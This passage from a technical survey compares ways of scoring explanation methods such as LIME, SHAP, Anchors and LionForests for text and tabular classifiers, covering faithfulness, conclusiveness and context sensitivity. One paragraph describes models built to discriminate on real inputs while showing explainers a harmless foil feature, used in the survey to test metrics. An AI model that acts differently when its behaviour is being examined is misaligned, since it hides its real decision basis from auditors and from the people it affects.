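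Guo and colleagues note that different metrics often give conflicting results, and they propose a theorem to resolve this. They prove that if one set of importance scores always correlates best with the effects of removal, whichever groups of features one removes, then those scores are optimal on all ten metrics. The running example does not meet this condition. Deleting "good" from the full sentence lowers the probability of "negative", so "good" should have a positive score. But deleting both "not" and "good" lowers the probability less than deleting "not" alone, so "good" should have a negative score. A single score cannot be both positive and negative, so the theorem does not apply to a classifier that handles negation in this way.

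Guo and colleagues train a neural network to produce the explanations. They collect explanations from existing methods, discard those that score poorly on the ten metrics, and train the network on the rest, with a second objective that directly rewards the correlation. On 12 tasks with images, text and tables, the network had the highest overall faithfulness across the ten metrics. Since those metrics also guided its training, the result shows that they can be optimised, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are closer to what drives the models' outputs.

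### Lost evidence or broken text

The main objection to deletion tests is that a drop in probability has two possible causes. Deleting a word may remove evidence, or it may produce text so unlike the training data that the model responds erratically. Suppose a classifier returned 0.5 for anything ungrammatical. Deleting "a" from "not a good film" would lower the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.5, and "a" would get a comprehensiveness score of 0.4 even though it isn't evidence for anything.

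Pham and colleagues showed in experiments that the damage grows with the number of missing words. The objection is therefore weakest for single deletions, stronger for AOPC's 50% cut-off, and strongest for the sufficiency gap, which often keeps only a few words.

A comparison with random deletions partly addresses the concern that deleting words changes the prediction only because it breaks the text. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured an average comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME's ranking and 0.058 for a random one. Random deletions also break the text, so broken text alone is unlikely to explain a threefold difference, unless LIME happens to choose the words whose removal most damages the grammar.

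A more thorough remedy is to retrain the model. In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the analyst removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test input, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on altered inputs like those it is tested on, but it may use evidence that the original model ignored. If the original classifier relied on "awful", and "waste" always appears beside it, the retrained classifier can use "waste" instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then give "awful" a low score, although the original predictions depended on it. ROAR measures how much information was carried only by the removed words, and it requires a new round of training for every explanation method and every cut-off.

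Replacing parts of the text with natural alternatives lets a test use the original model and avoids broken sentences. However, Pham and colleagues found that such a test tends to favour explanation methods that alter text in the same way.

Another approach weakens words instead of removing them. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) argue that complete removal gives inaccurate measurements, so *EvalxNLP*, their software package for comparing explanation methods, uses "soft" versions of the two scores. These randomly drop some elements of each word's embedding, with the number dropped depending on the word's importance. This changes the input less, but a partly erased embedding does not correspond to any word, and the analyst needs access to the network's internals.

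### Training the model for the test

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues proposed a definition of faithfulness that builds in an answer to the objection. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance *ξ* if it meets two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the attributions predict the observed effects of the interventions to within *ξ*.
- *Validity*: the model's training covered the altered inputs, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

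Agreement is stricter than comprehensiveness because it checks the attribution values as well as their ranking. It also depends on the family of interventions. The equal-weight fit predicts that deleting "not" will change the probability by 0.55, but the true change is 0.8. The fit is also off by 0.25 for deleting "good", and exact for deleting both words. Its tolerance is therefore 0.25, whether the family contains only the single deletions or the joint deletion as well. Attributions of −0.8 and −0.2, the effects of the single deletions, are exact for those deletions. For the joint deletion, they predict a change of 1.0 when the true change is 0.5, so they are worse than the equal-weight fit on the larger family. Which list is more faithful depends on which changes matter, so an evaluation has to specify them.

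Most deletion tests are not valid for ordinary classifiers, because these models have never seen a text with half its words missing. Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore masked words, so it is used to masked text. They point out that developers can also add masking when they fine-tune an existing model. Either way, the model that has seen the masks is also the one people use, which is not the case with ROAR.

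An analyst who can only query someone else's classifier cannot use this solution. Masking also tests something slightly different from deletion. A model trained with masks may treat a masked "not" as an unknown word, which could still be "not", and so predict less confidently. Deleting the word leaves "a good film", which is clearly positive. Even valid interventions do not guarantee agreement, because the effects of "not" and "good" would still interact.

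### AXE: scoring explanations on real data

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, gave up altered inputs altogether. They start from three principles for any score of a local explanation:

- *Local contextualization*: the best explanation may differ from one input to another.
- *Model relativism*: the best explanation may differ from one model to another.
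- *On-manifold evaluation*: the score should not change if the model's behaviour changes only on inputs unlike real data. (The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.)

Scores that compare explanations with a fixed correct answer violate the first two principles. For a linear model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3, researchers commonly treat the coefficients as the correct explanation of every input. Scores that check only the order and sign of the coefficients would be the same if they were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although these are very different models. Scores based on perturbing the input satisfy the first two principles but violate the third.

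Rawal and colleagues' alternative, AXE, measures how well the features an explanation names can predict the black box's output. For an input *x*, it works as follows:

1. Take the *n* features with the largest absolute attributions.
2. Remove all other features from the dataset.
3. Find the *k* data points nearest to *x* on the features that remain.
4. Predict the black box's label for *x* from its labels for those neighbours.

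The score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is right. To avoid choosing *n*, an analyst can compute the score for every *n* and take the area under the curve. In one example, four methods were used to explain why a neural network classified a patient as diabetic. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4.

### The case against perturbation scores

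Rawal and colleagues argue that the choice of perturbation score determines which explanation method scores best, just as a fidelity score favours the surrogate fitted to the same samples. With squared error and Gaussian noise around the input, LIME's explanation scores best, and as the noise shrinks, the best-scoring explanation becomes the gradient. If the neighbours are instead made by replacing feature values with the dataset's averages, and are suitably weighted, SHAP's explanation scores best.

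The experiments focus on two scores, PGI and PGU. PGI measures the average change in the output when random noise is added to the most important features. It resembles comprehensiveness, which deletes those features instead. PGU adds noise to the unimportant features, so a smaller change is better. In an artificial example, the model returned 1 if the first of two features was positive and 0 otherwise, so only that feature mattered. For a point at (2, 2), an explanation that named the first feature scored about 1.0 on AXE, and one that named the second scored about 0.5. Both scored zero on PGI until the noise was wide enough to cross the boundary, and by then many of the noisy inputs no longer resembled the data.

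Faithfulness metrics can be tested on models built to mislead explanation methods. Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 how to build a model that discriminates on real inputs but not on the synthetic ones that LIME or SHAP generates, so that the explanation names a harmless "foil" feature. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from data on credit, reoffending and crime rates. They wrote some explanations that named the protected feature, such as race, that decided the outcome, and others that named a foil. A good metric should give the true explanations higher scores. AXE scored them higher for all ten models, while PGI failed on three and PGU on seven. For one credit model, PGI gave the true explanation 0.032 and the false one 0.148, while AXE gave them 1.000 and 0.680.

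They also compared seven explanation methods on four standard datasets. PGI and PGU ranked an explainer that assigns random importance particularly well.

### Why some questions need altered text

Deletion tests can be defended against several of these points. The argument that a test favours certain methods by design applies most directly to fidelity, where the score and the surrogate can share an objective. Comprehensiveness doesn't use the surrogate's outputs. Among linear surrogates, the equal-weight fit has the highest possible R² over all deletions from "not a good film", yet the fit with LIME's default weights scores better on AOPC. PGI is insensitive in the artificial example partly because the model returns only 0 or 1. If the model returned a probability, PGI could detect small changes well before the label flips.

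Deceptive models are a more serious problem, and an auditor who suspects deception should not rely on synthetic inputs. But such a model has to detect the synthetic inputs, which should be harder if the altered texts are natural. Most developers who test their own classifiers have no reason to suspect this kind of deception.

AXE cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from one that merely occurs with it. If "awful" and "waste" always occur together, they have the same nearest neighbours and get the same score, whichever one the classifier relies on. Deleting each word in turn would reveal the difference. Rawal and colleagues' results on the crime data may reflect this problem. Explanations that included neither the protected feature nor a foil scored about 0.79, although the model used only the protected feature. Either the features in those explanations correlate with the protected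 one, or one prediction is so common that almost any neighbours will agree on it.

The on-manifold principle rules out any score that separates a classifier that relies on "awful" from one that relies on "waste", because their predictions differ only on texts that nobody writes. That is reasonable if the explanation only has to help someone predict the model's output on familiar data, which is the purpose Rawal and colleagues take from user studies. It is a poor fit for debugging, where a developer wants to know which of the two words the classifier depends on because one of them may disappear from future data.

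Text raises a further difficulty for AXE, which Rawal and colleagues' experiments on tables do not address. If the features are words and "not" is the only one selected, the nearest neighbours of "not a good film" are all the reviews that contain "not", including many positive ones. AXE could therefore give "not" a poor score, even though deleting it reverses the prediction.

### LIME in 2019 and 2020

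Two early studies evaluated LIME on classifiers built with BERT and reached opposite conclusions. DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME beat gradients and attention on both comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap in six of seven datasets. The exception was a collection of long medical articles, on which the classifier performed badly.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) masked from 0 to 100% of the words in steps of 10, starting with those the explanation ranked most important. They recorded the classifier's F1 score at each step and calculated the area under the curve. A lower area is better, since F1 should fall early if the ranking is right. They repeated this for three datasets and three kinds of network, with five training runs each, and concluded that gradient-based methods were the most faithful.

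The studies share two datasets, film reviews and e-SNLI. In e-SNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The masking rows below are for BERT, with each word's gradient vector reduced to one number, its length.

| Test | Better | LIME | Gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | higher | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Comprehensiveness, film reviews | higher | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.058 |
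| Sufficiency gap, e-SNLI | lower | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.487 |
| Sufficiency gap, film reviews | lower | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| Masking curve, e-SNLI | lower | 48.1 | 38.0 | 56.1 |
| Masking curve, film reviews | lower | 59.0 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

On film reviews, LIME did worse than a random order in the masking test, and gradients did no better than random. Several differences between the studies' designs might explain this. DeYoung and colleagues stopped after half the words and tracked the probability of the predicted class. Atanasova and colleagues continued until no words were left and used an F1 score, which depends on the correct labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against that dependence. DeYoung and colleagues also used a different classifier, with a second network on top of BERT.

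Small choices within a method also affect its score. When Atanasova and colleagues multiplied gradients by the input and combined the results by vector length, the method scored 37.1 on e-SNLI, the best result for BERT. Averaging the same numbers instead gave 57.0, slightly worse than random. LIME's scores also varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 10.8 on e-SNLI and 13.7 on film reviews, so its deficit of about ten points is less certain than it looks. Neither study supports a general ranking of LIME against gradient methods.

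In both studies, the more plausible explanations were not always the more faithful ones. On DeYoung and colleagues' film reviews, attention agreed best with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods.

### Surrogates since 2025

Dhaini and colleagues used EvalxNLP to compare eight methods on film reviews, with a multilingual transformer as the classifier. DeepLIFT, which traces differences in a network's internal signals back to the input, had the best overall faithfulness, especially on the soft scores. SHAP best matched human-marked reasons, and Integrated Gradients gave the most concise explanations. LIME did not rank first on any of these three properties. Because the comparison used only one classifier and one dataset, it does not settle the disagreement between the two earlier rankings.

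Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, used a simpler test, removing the top one to four words and recording how far accuracy fell. PLEX is a small neural network that learns to imitate LIME's or SHAP's attributions from the classifier's embeddings. It then explains new sentences without perturbing them, taking about half a second for a short sentence, while LIME or SHAP with 256 samples takes nearly six seconds. Across four tasks, including detecting fake news and signs of depression, removing PLEX's top words lowered accuracy about as much as removing LIME's or SHAP's. For two of the six emotions in one task, removing PLEX's words lowered accuracy more.

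This shows that PLEX closely reproduces LIME's explanations, including any faults, but comparing the two cannot show whether LIME is faithful. In the emotion task, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top two words overlapped by only 55% and their top three by about 50%. Removing the words chosen by either method still reduced accuracy by similar amounts. The test can therefore expose a bad explanation, but it apparently does not distinguish well between two reasonable ones.

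A newer competitor to surrogates is to ask the model to explain its own decision. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three large language models decide whether two records, such as those for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, describe the same thing, and score how much each word or field contributed to the decision. The prompts did not specify how to work out the scores, and the models gave largely inconsistent answers when asked what procedure they had followed.

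They compared these self-explanations with established post-hoc methods on ten datasets, using masking to test faithfulness. One method, LEMON, is a version of LIME for pairs of records (unrelated to the method of the same name for tabular data). Another, CERTA, copies values from other real records until the decision flips, then counts how often each field was changed. The self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, while the post-hoc explanations were significantly more trustworthy.

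A masking test gives LEMON an advantage because LEMON fits its surrogate to masked records. CERTA benefits less because its perturbations contain real values. The self-explanations also agreed poorly with evidence about which changes would reverse the decision, so the masking test alone is unlikely to explain their poor results.

Post-hoc methods are more reliable but expensive, because each perturbation requires another call to a language model, whereas a self-explanation comes with the prediction. Teofili and colleagues combined the two in ELLMER, which collects the features listed in the model's self-explanations under three different prompts and uses them to decide which perturbations to try first. Its explanations were comparable in quality to those of the post-hoc methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost.

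## Whether the explanation settles the prediction (conclusiveness)

An explanation can identify the right word but give it too little weight to settle the prediction. Cai and colleagues describe a neural network that was 99% confident that the review "the desserts were very bland" is negative. LIME ranked "bland" first, but with a weight they considered much too low for such a confident prediction. A random forest was less confident in its prediction for "i love this story", yet LIME's weights were larger. They suspect that LIME's weights are not comparable from one prediction to another.

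A larger weight would not have settled the prediction either. One of the sentences that XPROB generated around this review was "the desserts are very delicious too bland", which the network classified as positive. Conversely, a word with a small weight may guarantee the prediction. Suppose a review contains three words, each of which is enough for a classifier to give the negative class a probability of 1. Adding one of these words changes the output only when the other two are missing. If all deletions count equally, that happens a quarter of the time, so the word's weight is 0.25. With five such words, each would have a weight of only 0.06, even though any one of them guarantees a negative prediction whichever other words are deleted.

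An explanation is *conclusive* if the conditions it states guarantee the prediction, whatever else changes within a specified range. A weight instead describes how much a word changes the output on average.

### Conclusive rules for random forests

*Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2021) introduced the term "conclusive" for if-then rules. Its method, LionForests, explains individual predictions of a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. A typical rule is "if 2 ≤ *f*₁ ≤ 10 and 0.5 ≤ *f*₃ ≤ 1.2, then class *c*".

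Let *h* be the forest, *x* the input and *c* the predicted class. Write *x*[*i* → *v*] for the input with the value of feature *i* changed to *v*. A rule is conclusive if it meets two conditions:

- *h*(*x*[*i* → *v*]) = *c* for every feature *i* in the rule and every value *v* within the rule's range for it.
- *h*(*x*[*i* → *v*]) = *c* for every feature *i* that the rule omits and every possible value *v*.

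This formula changes one feature at a time, but Mollas and colleagues write in the text that changing the "excluded features" to any possible value must not affect the prediction, which suggests that several may change together.

The difference matters when evidence is redundant, as in the review where either "awful" or "dreadful" is enough for "negative". If no other word has any effect, no single deletion changes the prediction, so the formula counts the rule "if the review contains 'film', then negative" as conclusive, although it mentions neither of the real reasons. Deleting both "awful" and "dreadful" changes the prediction even though "film" is still there. Under a stricter definition, a rule is conclusive over a set of altered inputs if every input in the set that satisfies the rule gets the class *c*. The set can include inputs with several changes at once, which allows this definition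 to reject the "film" rule.

With two classes, the way LionForests builds its rules protects against joint changes too. Suppose 89 of 100 trees vote for the predicted class. Each tree reaches its vote by a path of conditions, such as "*f*₁ is above 0.45". LionForests keeps at least 51 of the 89 paths and tries to choose ones that involve few features. For each feature in these paths, the rule gives the range that satisfies all of them. While every feature in the rule stays within its range, the 51 trees follow the same paths and cast the same votes. The other 49 cannot outvote them, however many features change. (The forests in the experiments average the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes, so LionForests adds a condition on the average.)

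With more than two classes, LionForests can discard fewer paths. If the votes are 45, 35 and 20, it has to keep 91 of the 100 paths, because the nine discarded trees could then raise the second class to at most 44 votes, below the first class's 45.

The guarantee has two gaps, one of which concerns categorical features. In a census example, the rule for a person from the United States omits native country, but LionForests separately lists two countries that could change the prediction. Mollas and colleagues tried 39 countries not on the list, and the prediction stayed the same. A user therefore needs the list of exceptions as well as the rule.

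The other gap concerns numerical predictions, which LionForests gives as a value plus or minus an error. It calculates the error by moving each discarded tree to its most extreme possible output and averaging the shifts. Upward and downward shifts can cancel, so the stated error is not a guaranteed limit. If one tree's most extreme shift is +10 and another's is −10, the calculated error is zero, even though some input might move both trees in the same direction. The gap would matter to anyone who wanted a rule to guarantee a classifier's probability as well as its label.

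### Anchors and the 95% threshold

LionForests needs access to the forest's individual trees, so it cannot explain a black box. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed a method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but its explanations guarantee the prediction with high probability rather than certainty.

For text, an *anchor* is a set of words *A* from the input. Let *ŷ*(*z*) be the class that the black box predicts for a text *z*. The anchor's precision is

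*precision*(*A*) = P( *ŷ*(*z*) = *ŷ*(*x*) | *z* contains every word in *A* )

where *z* is a random perturbation of the input *x*. Its coverage is the share of texts that contain every word in *A*. Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 1 − *ε*, and *ε* is 0.05 by default. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, show the anchor for a positive restaurant review: "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its precision is 0.97, and its coverage is 0.12 because 12% of the reviews in the dataset contain all four words.

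Checking every set of words would take too long, so Anchors builds the rule step by step, as *MAnchors* (2025) describes:

1. Start with an empty rule.
2. Form candidate rules by adding each remaining condition in turn.
3. Draw perturbations that satisfy each candidate and estimate its precision. A statistical procedure called KL-LUCB decides how many samples this takes.
4. If any candidate reaches the threshold, return the one with the highest coverage. Otherwise keep the most precise candidate and go back to step 2.

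The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) adds that Anchors extends the *k* best candidate rules at each step, not just one. As a rule grows, its coverage falls and its precision usually rises.

The released software for text simplifies the search by looking for the shortest anchor that reaches the threshold. It samples texts by replacing each word outside the anchor with the placeholder "UNK" with probability one half. If coverage means the share of samples that contain the anchor when any word can be replaced this way, it is (1/2)^|*A*| for an anchor of |*A*| words. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) points out that maximising coverage is then the same as minimising length. Common and rare words affect this coverage equally, although a rule about a rare word applies to far fewer real texts.

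A precise anchor can also omit a word that the prediction depends on. Lopardo and colleagues proved that this can happen if the word occurs often enough in the text. Suppose a classifier predicts "negative" only if a review contains both "terrible" and "food", and "food" occurs five times. Anchors replaces each occurrence independently with probability one half, so at least one of the five remains in 31 of 32 samples on average. The anchor "terrible" therefore has a precision of 0.97 by itself, and the explanation leaves out "food".

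### Deleting, replacing and adding words

In the running example, the anchor "not" is fully conclusive under deletion. Eight of the sixteen versions of "not a good film" contain "not", and the probability of "positive" is 0.1 or 0.3 in all of them. The prediction is therefore the same in all eight, and "not" has a precision of 1. The sufficiency gap tests only one of these versions, the word "not" alone. The other three words each have a precision of 0.5, so Anchors would return "not" after one step.

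Suppose the classifier gives "not a bad film" a 0.8 probability of being positive. If the perturbations can replace words, "not" no longer guarantees a positive label. If they keep "bad" half the time and replace it with "good" in a share *q* of the remaining cases, and no other replacement changes the label, the precision of "not" is 1 − *q*/2. At *q* = 0.1, the precision is 0.95, which just meets the threshold. At *q* = 0.5, it is 0.75, and the anchor must also include "bad".

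This is a practical problem because Anchors has more than one version. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the 2018 paper describes replacing words with similar words of the same part of speech, whereas the released software replaces them with "UNK" unless the user chooses replacement by BERT. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so similarity measures based on usage often rate them as close. The paper's method might therefore often test "not a bad film", which the software's default never does.

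Even "not" and "good" together do not guarantee a negative prediction if people can add other words. A sensible classifier should label "not only a good film but a great one" as positive, although the phrase contains both words. Anyone who claims that an explanation is conclusive therefore needs to specify which changes to the text the claim covers.

A wider set of changes to the input can reveal more about the model. In a 2016 forerunner of Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a system that answers questions about pictures by altering the questions with a simple language model trained on word pairs. As long as a question contained "many", the system answered "2" about 95% of the time, whether the question was about people, zebras or planes.

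### Sufficiency and consistency on real inputs

Another option is to test the explanation on real inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) define two measures for this in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. Let *e*(*x*) be the explanation for input *x*, and let *x*′ be another input drawn from the data the classifier is used on.

*sufficiency*(*x*) = P( *ŷ*(*x*′) = *ŷ*(*x*) | *e*(*x*) also holds for *x*′ )

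*consistency*(*x*) = P( *ŷ*(*x*′) = *ŷ*(*x*) | *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) )

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Sufficiency is the share of all photos with a zebra that get the label "savannah", including those for which the method gives a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". Consistency is the same share, calculated only over photos for which the method gives the explanation "contains a zebra".

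Sufficiency and consistency can differ widely. "Contains 'not'" would probably have low sufficiency as an explanation of a negative review, since many positive reviews also contain "not". Its consistency could still be high if the method gives this explanation only for negative reviews.

For an anchor, sufficiency is precision measured on real inputs instead of perturbations. Dasgupta and colleagues measured both properties for a linear classifier of film reviews, using samples of 1,000 reviews and four ways of highlighting words.

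| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores in the last row are zero because the estimator gives zero to an explanation that applies to only one input, and no other review in the sample contained the same words. By definition, a rule that lists every word of a review has a true value of 1 on both scores. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that if every explanation is unique, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful method from one that is right half the time. Scoring unique explanations as zero also lowers the other results, so the 0.61 for Anchors is probably an underestimate.

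Long, specific explanations are harder to read and to verify, because the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of distinct explanations. When a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as both the model and its explanation, the true scores were 1, but it took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach 0.9.

Both measures also depend on where people use the classifier. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably leave out marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

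### Using the explanation to change the prediction

Conclusiveness concerns changes that should leave the prediction alone. *Prescriptivity*, one of the LEAF measures by Amparore and colleagues, concerns the change that should reverse it. It starts from the surrogate *g* and finds *x*′, the point closest to the input at which *g* gives exactly one half. It then checks how close the black box is to one half at that point:

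*prescriptivity* = max(0, 1 − 2 · |*f*(*x*′) − ½|)

For a linear surrogate with weights *w*, the change in feature *i* is (½ − *g*(*x*)) · *wᵢ* / Σ*wⱼ*². (The paper prints the inverse of *wᵢ* instead. If several features change and each moves by that amount, the surrogate overshoots one half.)

In one example, a neural network gave a fictional patient a heart risk of 0.81. Following SHAP's explanation, Amparore and colleagues changed three features, including lowering her systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5. The network's output fell to about 0.49, which gives a prescriptivity of 0.98. Such successes depended heavily on the type of black box. On drug-consumption data, SHAP's explanations were highly prescriptive for linear and logistic classifiers and moderately prescriptive for random forests. For neural networks, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, neither LIME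 nor SHAP gave prescriptive explanations, however many features they included.

Prescriptivity is highest when the black box's output at *x*′ is on the decision boundary, whether or not the class changes. If the black box gives 0.9 at *x*′, the class has changed decisively, but the prescriptivity is only 0.2. If it gives 0.51 for a patient who started at 0.81, the prescriptivity is 0.98 even though the class hasn't changed.

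This problem is worse for text because a word can only be kept or deleted. For the equal-weight fit of "not a good film", the formula's recommendation is to remove about half of "not". A version for text could instead delete the fewest words needed to change the surrogate's label, then check whether the black box's label changes too. In this example, that means deleting "not". The surrogate then gives 0.775 and the black box 0.9, so both labels change and the recommendation works.

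A word can be conclusive even when deleting it would not change the prediction. If a text contains both "awful" and "dreadful", the presence of "awful" guarantees a negative prediction, but deleting it leaves the prediction negative because "dreadful" remains.

### What a list of weights would need

An anchor comes with a condition that anyone can check, such as whether a text contains certain words. A list of weights has no such condition, so Dasgupta and colleagues study only the consistency of LIME and SHAP, not their sufficiency. To measure precision or sufficiency, an analyst first has to state where the list applies. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues did this for LIME by applying each explanation to all cases within a chosen distance of the original. They varied the distance and compared LIME with anchors on two tabular datasets, and the anchors were more precise at every level of coverage.

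For deletions, the weights themselves can sometimes show that a word settles the prediction. Suppose the prediction is "negative", and the claim is that it holds as long as the words in a set *A* remain. The surrogate's output is highest when all the other words with positive weights remain and those with negative weights are gone:

*g*_max = *w*₀ + Σ *wᵢ* (words in *A*) + Σ max(0, *wᵢ*) (all other words)

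where *w*₀ is the constant. If the surrogate's error on these texts is never more than *δ*, and *g*_max + *δ* is below 0.5, the black box must predict "negative" for all of them.

For "not" in the equal-weight fit, *g*_max is 0.725 − 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.225. The error is 0.125 everywhere, so the black box's output cannot exceed 0.35 (the true maximum is 0.3). The list therefore proves that "not" settles the verdict under deletion, but only when combined with the constant and the largest error, two numbers readers rarely get. Fidelity scores give only the average error. To find the largest error with certainty, the analyst would have to run the black box on every deletion that keeps "not", which would check the claim directly.

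Consistency is easier to apply to a list, because it only requires comparing explanations. SHAP's attributions and its constant add up to the black box's output, so two inputs with identical attributions and the same constant must get the same label. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that SHAP is perfectly consistent and LIME is not. In practice, two inputs almost never have identical attributions. On census data, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02, and it rose to 0.95 when they rounded the attributions coarsely. On chess data, it was zero with or without rounding. Consistency is also of limited use because a reader can work out the label from the list but does not learn which changes would leave the label the same.

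### LIME's output read as a rule

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) tested treating LIME's output as rules anyway. For tabular data, LIME attaches its weights to conditions such as "*x*₁ is above 5". They joined these conditions with "and", ignored the weights, and used the resulting rules to predict the positive class, such as a refused loan. The model they explained was also a set of rules, and it predicted "positive" if a case satisfied any of them.

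They report false positive rates of 19.78% on FICO credit data, 15.71% on German credit data and 3.33% on a set of loan applications. It would be easy to read the first figure as meaning that one in five cases that matched a LIME rule was wrong. The paper gives no formula, but by the usual definition the rate is

*false positive rate* = (cases that match a rule but that the model predicts negative) / (all cases that the model predicts negative)

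LIME's rules matched about a fifth of the cases that the model predicted negative. The share of matches that were wrong also depends on how many positive cases matched. For example, if 198 of 1,000 negative cases match, 20% of all matches are wrong when 800 positive cases also match, but 66% are wrong when only 100 do.

The rates probably also depend on the number of rules. Zhong and colleagues allowed up to 2,000 queries per dataset and appear to have pooled the explanations, so each case had many chances to match one. The loan figure of 3.33% represents at most three cases. The test set had 96 applications, so the figure must be one case in 30, two in 60 or three in 90.

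The results show that conditions taken from LIME are not always conclusive, since any rate above zero means that some matching cases got the other label. However, they do not measure how often a single explanation fails. The five other methods in the comparison necessarily scored zero because their explanations always included all the conditions of a rule in the model.

### Are conclusive explanations too long and too narrow?

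Mollas and colleagues acknowledge that conclusive rules are longer and cover fewer cases. Averaged over their datasets, LionForests rules had 7.66 conditions and covered 1.26% of cases, compared with 3.49 conditions and 14.79% for Anchors rules. The comparison is approximate because Anchors could not handle the three regression tasks. On three datasets, the LionForests rules covered no other case in the sample.

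Such a rule can be very narrow. In the census example, LionForests cut the rule from eleven conditions to four, but one of the four requires a capital gain between 5,119 and 5,316.5 dollars. The rule would not apply to a person whose gain was 200 dollars higher.

A long rule is not necessarily informative, because a conclusive rule stays conclusive whatever conditions are added to it. Zhong and colleagues exploit this to let companies explain decisions without revealing their models. If the model refuses everyone with an income below 5,000 dollars, their method might give the reason "income below 5,000 dollars and age at most 20". The model does refuse everyone who fits this description, but the reason hides the fact that age is irrelevant. In the extreme case, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused everybody with exactly the same credit history. Conclusiveness therefore has to be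 combined with a preference for short rules, which both LionForests and Anchors have.

Defenders of Anchors can reply that a stated precision is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues argued in 2016 that a rule so specific that only the explained example satisfies it is perfectly precise, "yet useless". An experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues supports them. For one person in the census data, an anchor with a precision threshold of 0.5 applied to 7,438 other people, and 95% of them got the same prediction. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule applied to only 1,690 people, and the share rose to 98%. Someone who wants to understand the model's general behaviour would reasonably prefer the first rule.

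Mollas and colleagues consider conclusiveness necessary for any method that gives users rules, and they use examples to show that competing methods lack it. For one banknote, Anchors gave the rule that a variance above 0.42 means "fake", but changing the kurtosis, which the rule left out, reversed the prediction. The LionForests rule included a range for kurtosis. However, a single exception does not refute a claim of 95% precision. Mollas and colleagues also report that Anchors' average precision on real cases was only 43%, which would be a more serious problem. They do not explain why it was so far below the method's usual target, so it is hard to tell whether the rules or the scoring were at fault.

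The reply fails when the changes that matter to a reader are rare among the samples. If 20 words of a review lie outside the anchor, the default sampling almost never replaces just one of them, so an anchor could have a precision of 0.97 and still fail for every single-word change. A person who edits a review, or an applicant who changes one detail on a form, makes this kind of small change, and may choose it because it is likely to alter the outcome.

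An analyst can address this by testing small changes separately. Deleting each of the 20 words, and then each pair, takes 210 queries. For larger changes, the analyst has to rely on a random sample. If 1,000 random perturbations produce no exception, the analyst can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than 0.3% of such perturbations. If none of the 210 deletions changes the prediction either, the analyst can report that the prediction holds under any one or two deletions, and give a precision for larger changes.

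## Whether the explanation respects context (context sensitivity)

The anchor "not" determines the prediction for "not a good film" under deletion, but it doesn't show how "good" affects the prediction in that sentence. An explanation is *context-sensitive* if a word's attribution reflects its effect among the words around it. The equal-weight fit fails this test because it gives "good" an attribution of +0.05, although the word's effect here is −0.2. It fails even though its R² is 0.83 and its labels are right in all four cases.

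### One number for two effects

The error comes from an *interaction*, the part of the two words' joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects:

*I* = *f*(both) − *f*(only "good") − *f*(only "not") + *f*(neither) = 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.6 = −0.5

The interaction is how much a word's effect changes when the other word is present. The effect of "good" falls from +0.3 to −0.2, and the effect of "not" falls from −0.3 to −0.8. If the interaction were zero, each word would have the same effect in every version of the sentence, and one number per word would be enough.

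When all combinations count equally, a word's attribution is halfway between its effects with and without the other word. Its effect in the full sentence is then the attribution plus half the interaction, which gives 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.2 for "good" and −0.55 − 0.25 = −0.8 for "not". Both attributions are off by 0.25, but only the one for "good" has the wrong sign. This error is most likely for words whose effects in different contexts nearly cancel, such as ordinary words of praise that sometimes follow a negation.

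More samples would not help, because +0.05 is the exact solution of the regression. A narrower kernel would move the attribution towards −0.2, but the explanation would then not show the +0.3. Fluent replacements for the missing words, such as those Mihaila and colleagues generate, change the sentences in the regression, but the explanation still gives each word a single number.

### What a word does here and what it does in general

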